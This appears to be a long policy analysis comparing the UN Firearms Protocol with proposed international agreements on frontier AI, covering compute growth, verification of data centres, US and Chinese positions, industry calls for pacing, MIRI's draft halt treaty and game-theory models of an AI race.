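Germany and China each took about two decades to ratify the Firearms Protocol. Guns changed so little in that time that the treaty still fitted the product when they joined. Factories still make rifles based on 1940s designs.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The Firearms Protocol took four years from adoption to enter into force. At the current rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow roughly forty-fold in that time. If only the richest companies could reach a limit on training compute when a treaty was adopted, many more would be able to reach it by the time the treaty took effect. Better training methods would also let developers stay under the limit while building models as capable as those that once exceeded it. The negotiators would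 need to include a way to change the limit quickly, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

Joining late also does more harm in AI than in arms. The Firearms Protocol was open for signature for a year and a half. On any of the measured lags, open-weight models would match the frontier models of the day an AI agreement was adopted well before a period that long ended, so a government that signed at the end of it would be joining when anyone could already download models that capable.

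The pace helps the parties in one respect, because computing power becomes outdated much faster than guns do. A state that loses access to new guns still has its old stock, and so do its criminals. But if a country with 10% of the world's computing power could get no new chips while the total grew 2.5-fold each year, its share would fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. China's share would not fall that far, since it makes some chips and smuggles others. Still, withholding chips can weaken an outsider within a couple of years, which no restriction on gun sales could do.

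### What outsiders can check

Verification looks easier for AI than for guns, at least until training ends. Someone can make a gun in a shed that looks like any other in satellite images. Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* warned that craft production and the adaptation of ordinary commercial technology are making weapons easier to acquire and harder to trace. Plans for largely 3D-printed guns circulate online, and these guns have no serial number unless the maker adds one. Governments have only recently started to respond through the UN's non-binding Programme of Action on small arms, whose technical group on new technologies was scheduled to meet for the first time in June 2026.

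The largest AI training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia without the company's help. They used commercial satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then worked out how much heat those units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so this gave them the power available to the computers, which was 286 megawatts across four buildings. They left out one zone whose buildings looked almost identical but had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of moving fans suggested the site was running.

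They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated the capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of that of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such an estimate can show that a country has not secretly built a rival to Colossus 2 on that site, but it is much too imprecise to show whether somebody has exceeded a cap by 20%.

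Figures for whole countries are less reliable. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, partly because the largest tenant files no public accounts in the United States and several big landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats its figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned construction for lack of information. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill eight sites the size of Huawei's, and many of these chips may be spread across ordinary data centres where no one is looking for them.

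Finding the chips also doesn't reveal what they are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Inspectors with access could look for signs of training, such as thousands of chips exchanging data constantly for weeks. They could also ask the developer to save copies of the model during training, then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check the results against the declared records. Both checks need the developer's cooperation, and neither is foolproof. In much recent training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes. While it is producing those attempts, the chips do much the same work as they do for customers.

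Once training is finished, frontier AI is no longer easier to monitor than guns. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and no inspector can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A gun carries a serial number that police can use to trace it to the factory years later. Anyone can test a published model, which may reveal that its developer has exceeded an agreed level of capability, but by then the model is already in circulation.

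On balance, a non-party does less damage because its data centres are visible. Other states can notice a large construction project many months before it produces a model, and they can respond by withholding chips or preparing defences, but they cannot demand entry to the site. Smaller projects are harder to see, so as smaller clusters become capable of training dangerous models, AI production will become less visible and more like gunmaking.

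### Governments as owners, buyers and users

Many governments own arms factories, and Efrat's survey suggested that those with state-owned exporters were less willing to regulate the trade. By that reasoning, AI should be easier to regulate, because private companies own most of the computing power in the United States. It is less clear whether this applies to China. Epoch AI's category of Chinese owners covers companies based in China, which doesn't imply that the government owns the chips, but the government has many ways of directing private companies.

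American companies would lose more sales than Chinese ones under an agreement that held back the newest models. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This gives the US government an economic reason to stay out of such an agreement, even though it doesn't own the companies.

Military use is a stronger reason. A government that wants rifles can choose among dozens of suppliers, and slightly better rifles seldom decide a war. Governments may expect a much larger advantage from better AI, in cyberattacks and intelligence as well as in weapons, and they have started to buy it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts are small for these companies, but they show that the US military wants the same kind of system the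 public uses.

An exemption for national security would weaken an agreement on frontier AI much more than it weakened the Firearms Protocol. Rifles sold under the Protocol's exemption are separate from those sold to commercial buyers, but a frontier model is general-purpose. If a developer could train one without limits because an army had ordered it, the same weights could later serve banks, hospitals and the public, or thieves could steal them. A state that joined with such an exemption might do nearly as much damage as one that never joined.

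## What the leading AI states have accepted and refused

The first international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, has an exemption for national security. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States signed it the same day, but the convention binds neither the United States nor China, which together host nearly all frontier training. The other texts they have accepted are political commitments, which a government can drop without breaking international law.

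| Text | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Political | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binds states that ratify it | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Political | Refused | Endorsed |
| UN vote on a scientific panel (February 2026) | Sets up an advisory body | Against | For |
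| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Political | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political | Agreed | Agreed |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Political | Signed | Outside |

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, keep enough documentation for people to challenge decisions that affect them, and provide remedies. Article 16 also requires them to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself. The convention sets no limit on training compute or model capabilities.

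The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Firearms Protocol needed forty ratifications. The convention can therefore take effect without any major AI producer, but at the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. The signatories then included the European Union, Israel, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The last three have not ratified the Firearms Protocol in over twenty years.

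China cannot sign the Council of Europe's AI convention because it took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to accede, but only if every party agrees. The Firearms Protocol, by contrast, was open to all states.

The convention's exemptions matter more than its membership. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a frontier model largely outside the convention, which would start to apply when people began to use the model.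 The Firearms Protocol does nearly the opposite, since it regulates how a factory makes an army rifle but exempts the sale of that rifle by one government to another.

The convention is also looser on private companies than on public authorities. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties to companies directly or address the risks companies create through "other appropriate measures". During the talks, the United States pressed for a text that would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. As with the Firearms Protocol, American negotiators won a weaker text, and the United States has not ratified it.

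The convention's enforcement is also light. Parties report to a conference within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation, and there are no inspections. Even if the United States ratified it, the convention would hardly be a supply-side treaty, because most of its duties concern how AI is used.

### The United States

The United States changed its policy on AI agreements when a new president took office in January 2025, much as it had on the Firearms Protocol in 2001. Under President Biden, it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It had also sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024.

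Three weeks after President Trump took office, the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed it. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and it put no duties on anyone, so the cost to American companies cannot explain the refusal. Vice-President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United Kingdom also refused, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

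In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with an AI system to verify compliance. The administration was evidently willing to consider international rules with compliance checks, at least on biological weapons, but it objected to rules on AI itself.

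The United States extended that objection to bodies with no power to make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to write reports and a yearly meeting for governments to discuss AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

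A few days later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than eighty other countries and organisations. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and emphasised access to AI and economic growth. The United States therefore seems willing to endorse texts that promote AI and give no international body a role in supervising it.

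Trump restated the position on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's Turkish report on the same speech, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), said he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strict American law as well as a treaty, while opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave room for domestic law. The Turkish version fits better with what Kratsios had been saying, but under either version, Trump refused the kind of agreement that would cap training.

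### A pact among suppliers

Days before that speech, the United States had led a different kind of agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. It came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Among the first reports, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, counted only nine.

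India, the US and eight other countries agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They aim to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, especially where China is involved. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups to coordinate this and no immediate trade restrictions. Each government therefore still decides what to withhold.

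The list omits two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Both may cooperate with the United States in other ways, and the Dutch government already restricts what ASML can sell to China. But a pact without them does not control the stages of the supply chain that have the fewest suppliers.

The declaration shows that the United States will organise a group of states around AI production when the purpose is to keep technology from a rival. It includes no restraints on American developers. On the day the members' names became public, China's foreign ministry rejected political divisions in AI and called for cooperation on governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

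### China

China has been much more willing than the United States to endorse global governance of AI. In October 2023 President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for international cooperation and human control of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. An action plan published at the same time supported a central role for the UN, shared technical standards, open-source AI and help for developing countries. It also called for risk assessments and for states to share information about threats.

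China's record at the UN matches this. It sponsored a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024 with American support. It also voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed.

None of this would limit what Chinese companies train. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan proposes a ceiling on training compute, a right for foreign inspectors to enter Chinese data centres, or a penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. China mostly offered help and a forum, and both would benefit a country that wants customers for its models and influence over technical standards. Its willingness to join such a body is therefore poor evidence that it would accept limits.

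The closest China has come to proposing a binding limit on AI is a 2022 paper for UN talks on conventional arms, in which it suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it were lethal, worked without any human control throughout its task, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately, and could learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so the ban would restrict China very little. China abstained when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The United States voted in favour, but voted against a follow-up in November 2025.

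China restricts its own developers through domestic law. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

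The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one aim. The draft would give China a legal way to stop the release of a dangerous model, a power that any agreement on open-weight models would need. But it would leave the current flow of open-weight models largely unchanged, and China can loosen the rules at any time because it has made no promise to another state.

China probably has reasons both to accept and to refuse limits on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the leaders' May 2026 summit, argued that China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also saw AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. A government in that position would want rules against accidents and misuse but would resist a slowdown, at least while it was behind.

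### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments also agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. Their only earlier shared pledge was made in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little had followed from it before the summit.

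The September summit in Washington gave the dialogue a name and added a channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the term Trump prefers for AI. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". China confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

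Neither government published a definition of an incident or said that it had to report one. Yang (2026) wrote in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that, by several accounts, the channel was for the moment an open line between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Such a line could help if each side suspected the other of an attack that an AI system had launched by accident. It would help less with a dangerous model spreading quietly, because officials can only pass on what their own experts have noticed.

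Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He also gave a narrower version, in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow a drone to choose a target alone if a person had started the operation, which the first version would not.

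In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report mentioned no agreement on military AI, so it is unclear whether Xi accepted what Bessent described or Bessent turned a general remark into a specific commitment. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

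"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's advice is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The 2024 nuclear pledge was stronger because it required human control, and it was clearer about which decision it covered. Neither government could easily check from outside whether the other was complying, because the same drone can fly with or without a human operator.

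The understanding may not have required the United States to change anything. A Pentagon directive from 2012, renewed in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both countries had declined a more detailed text earlier in the year. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

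Legally, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than a signature on a treaty. The Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements, and although states can bind themselves orally, neither account suggests that the presidents meant to. The understanding is mainly useful as a starting point, if officials go on to write down what it covers. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne expected them to settle unfinished business on tariffs there.

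Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between these restrictions and the military understanding. He may be right, since a promise about who launches an attack, unlike a cap on training, doesn't require either side to give up computing power.

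### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, wants a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host the summit. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

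Two of the four principles, incident reporting and independent safety checks, could place real duties on producers. The first would require developers to report failures they might prefer to hide, and the second would let outsiders examine a model. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) described the proposal as calling for both, along with human intervention. But the British government has not said who would do the checking, which models the proposal would cover, or what would happen to a developer that failed. Nor has it proposed a limit on training.

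The G20 is useful for this because the United States and China are both members. But it decides by consensus, so either country can weaken or block a declaration, and its declarations are not binding. When Burnham raised the idea at the UN in September, *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) noted that Trump rejected global AI rules. In the same speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI for defence, which gives Britain a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

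Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report relaying Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Burnham could copy New Delhi and accept a text mild enough for Washington, but this would add little to what the leading states have already endorsed. Keeping the demanding parts and going ahead with fewer states could bring in Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, but would leave out most of the world's frontier developers unless their governments changed their minds.

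The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because developers could avoid strict rules that applied in only one medium-sized country. But British ministers also gave unfinished European law as a reason for not ratifying the Firearms Protocol, and Britain still had not ratified it after that law was finished. If the compact stalls, Britain may have neither an international agreement nor its own AI bill.

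### Producers who ask for limits

The domestic politics of AI differ from those of guns because some AI producers are asking for limits on themselves. American gun owners fought international gun treaties, and gunmakers had no commercial reason to support them.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

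*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These proposals are mostly for American law, and a company head can't commit a government, but they are more specific than any declaration the United States or China has endorsed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had already pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, and no government enforces the pledge.

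The industry is divided over regulation, though. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI laws. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive backed a slowdown.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to an industry using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025.

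The argument has some merit. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 10% at one that earns $200 million. The government's power to block training could also hurt newcomers most, because established developers would already have trained their models and would know the officials. When company heads warn that their product is dangerous, they are also telling customers that it is powerful.

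Some parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up, so a leader trying to protect its lead would have little reason to request it. Many of the 1,100 employees probably own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. More basically, a rule can help the company that asked for it and still reduce a danger. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to protect their exports, and the convention still banned the weapons. Sacks's objection is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the rules, and to scale the cost of the rules to a developer's size, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary.

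The other main objection is that restraint would hand the lead to China. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public American ones. If American companies lost 90 days and Chinese companies lost none, that lead would almost disappear.

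A 90-day wait would set a company back by less than 90 days of progress, because it could still sell the new model and carry on research with its older ones. It would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given its research. That loss is modest if AI gives researchers a small boost and much larger if it does most of their work. The risk that Amodei wants to control is greatest in the second case, so the safety benefit and the competitive disadvantage rise together. The loss would also recur with each new generation of models.

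Supporters of pacing can reply that China's shortage of chips gives the United States some room to slow down, and that Chinese developers would advance more slowly if they had less to copy. The employees answer the objection more fully in their letter by asking for an international effort. If China slowed down too, the United States could do so without losing its lead. The United States would need a way to check that China had slowed, which is why the employees ask for tools first.

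The objection is therefore much stronger against an American law that China ignores than against an agreement that binds both countries. The Trump administration uses the rivalry with China to argue against such a law, but it also rejects global governance, which makes an agreement harder to reach. It would have to give up one of those positions before AI companies' support could lead to a treaty. That may be easier than changing the politics of guns, because no mass movement of voters sees a limit on training compute as a threat to a constitutional right.

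## How proposed AI agreements would work if the United States or China stayed out

Governments have not begun to negotiate a limit on frontier AI, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several proposed agreements. Some would need the United States and China to join from the first day, while others would start without them. The table compares four kinds of agreement, the last of which is closest to the Firearms Protocol.

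| Agreement | Who must join | What it limits | How parties check | What non-parties face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt led by the two leaders | The United States and China | Training compute and some research | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence | Loss of chips and trade, and force as a last resort |
| Coalition of middle powers | States with a fifth of world GDP and a fifth of its people | The most dangerous AI research | The same methods, once enough states join | Penalties that rise to economic isolation |
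| Market-access rule | Only the territory that sets the rule | Sale of models there | Documents and tests | Their companies must comply or leave |
| Broad convention | Any agreed number of states | Very little | Reports from governments | Nothing |

### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers expect artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China first agree to stop its development, possibly for decades, and then bring in other countries. *An international treaty to implement a global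 compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

MIRI's draft measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so no company could train a new model at even a tenth of that scale. People could keep using existing models.

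Owners of more than 16 H100 chips would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit fits the cap of 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would need about four years to reach. They could reach the approval threshold of 10²² in two weeks, so the owner of a small private cluster could evade the approval rule but not easily the ban.

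The draft's most intrusive part is its restriction on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and the cap would do little to limit capabilities. Parties would therefore ban work on much more efficient training and on faster AI chips. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

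An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and help the others make sure it could not then race ahead in AI development.

Non-parties would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. In a November 2025 post about states outside the agreement, MIRI added import bans on those states' AI services and a ban on helping their research, which would apply to parties' citizens even when abroad. If these measures failed, parties could sabotage or attack an AI project. An earlier version of *Article XII* allowed such action against any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non‑Party". A treaty cannot by itself make such action against non-parties lawful, because it does not bind states that have not joined. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence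 or with the Security Council's approval, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

Others want the same two states to slow down instead of stopping. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on a July plan for a "verified slowdown", under which AI development that might otherwise take one year would take perhaps a decade.

### Whether restraint would be rational for both

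In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on what each government expects to gain and lose.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a simple game that can test the claim. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps its normal pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. Exactly one country develops the technology first. That country receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later.

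To see how the game works, suppose that A is 100 and B is 20. If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it always wins. Any race also costs each country R in expected harm, because a disaster would hurt both. (These numbers, and the rule that a lone racer always wins, are simplifications for illustration.)

| What the two countries do | Payoffs if the harm is 20 | Payoffs if the harm is 50 |
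|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both race | 40 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, 0 for the other | 50 for the racer, −30 for the other |

When the harm is 20, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 40, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can reach the better outcome on its own.

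When the harm is 50, each country does better by holding back if the other does (60 rather than 50), but still does better by racing if the other races (10 rather than −30). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) described US–China competition in these terms, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argued that states race only if they expect others to.

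Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust, or on a substitute for it. A country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than (A − B)/2R. With a harm of 50 it would have to be at least 80% sure, and with a harm of 100 at least 40% sure. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in words in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, and concludes that a pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes more than it needs trust. Inspections matter because they can make a government more confident that its rival is holding back without changing its opinion of that rival.

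Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds for the two states together if the shared harm is large. But holding back while the other races is rational for either state only if a second racer would make the harm much worse. In the example, if one racer causes a harm of 50, two would have to cause more than 90. This could happen if rivalry led both to abandon safety work or risk a war, but it is a much stronger assumption than a large shared harm. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of Roussel and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, makes the suitably limited claim that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that self-interest favours a moratorium under certain conditions.

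The size of the prize is the most disputed of those conditions. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments will rationally ignore the danger because it falls on everyone, while supremacy goes only to the winner. In the game, this makes the gap between A and B enormous. But a country destroyed by a disaster cannot enjoy supremacy, so a 50% chance of extinction also halves the value of winning. The argument works only if leaders fear a rival's victory almost as much as extinction, as some may. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects AI arms control altogether and stresses how much AI could add to a state's power.

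The game also treats the two countries as equals, which they are not. Suppose that the United States would win four times out of five if both held back. Restraint would then be worth 84 to the United States but only 36 to China, which could get 50 by racing alone. China would therefore refuse a deal that the United States wanted, even though both faced the same harm. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal. In the example, China would accept if a threat lowered its payoff from racing by more than 14, or if a concession raised its payoff from restraint by as much. MIRI's draft offers a concession of this kind, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up the American lead.

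Both governments also have to believe the harm is serious. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and see the same risks. If American leaders put the harm at 20 and Chinese leaders put it at 50, the United States will race. China will expect this and race too, however worried it is. Trump's view that AI is "almost completely good" suggests that the two governments may see the harm differently, with each fitting a different column of the table.

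### A halt with one leader missing

If the United States stayed out of MIRI's agreement, the Executive Council would lose one of its two founding members and nobody could issue the joint approvals. Drafters could rewrite those rules more easily than they could replace the country with most of the world's AI computing power. China would also have little reason to go ahead, so the halt would probably never start. In the example with a harm of 50, a country that holds back while its rival races gets −30, the worst result in the table.

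If China stayed out, the remaining parties would have more power over it, because the United States and its allies could refuse to sell it chips, memory and chipmaking machines. But the cap is so low that China already has far more hardware than it would need to break it. Epoch AI estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of those, running at half their rated speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Withholding new chips would limit how far China could move beyond today's frontier, but could not keep it below the cap.

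If China stayed out, American companies would stop while Chinese companies could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which fits the measured lags of three to seven months. They expect a halt by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, to gain perhaps a couple of years. The agreement would therefore lose most of its value without China, even if every other country joined.

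If either country stayed out, the parties would also be less committed to the agreement. In a post on non-parties, MIRI warned that researchers could move abroad, that companies could send forbidden work to unmonitored countries, and that firms outside the agreement could undercut those that had to pay for compliance. A party that doubted outsiders could be stopped might abandon the agreement and race to develop AI itself. MIRI still concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". That is reasonable if only smaller states stay out, because a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny chips to almost anyone else. The reasoning does not extend to an agreement without the United States or China, and MIRI itself calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

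MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) recommends thinking of the agreement as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison explains why the draft gives its members such strong powers. It also shows how much the draft depends on a shared view of the threat, because such an alliance cannot form if one of the two main powers thinks the danger is the other.

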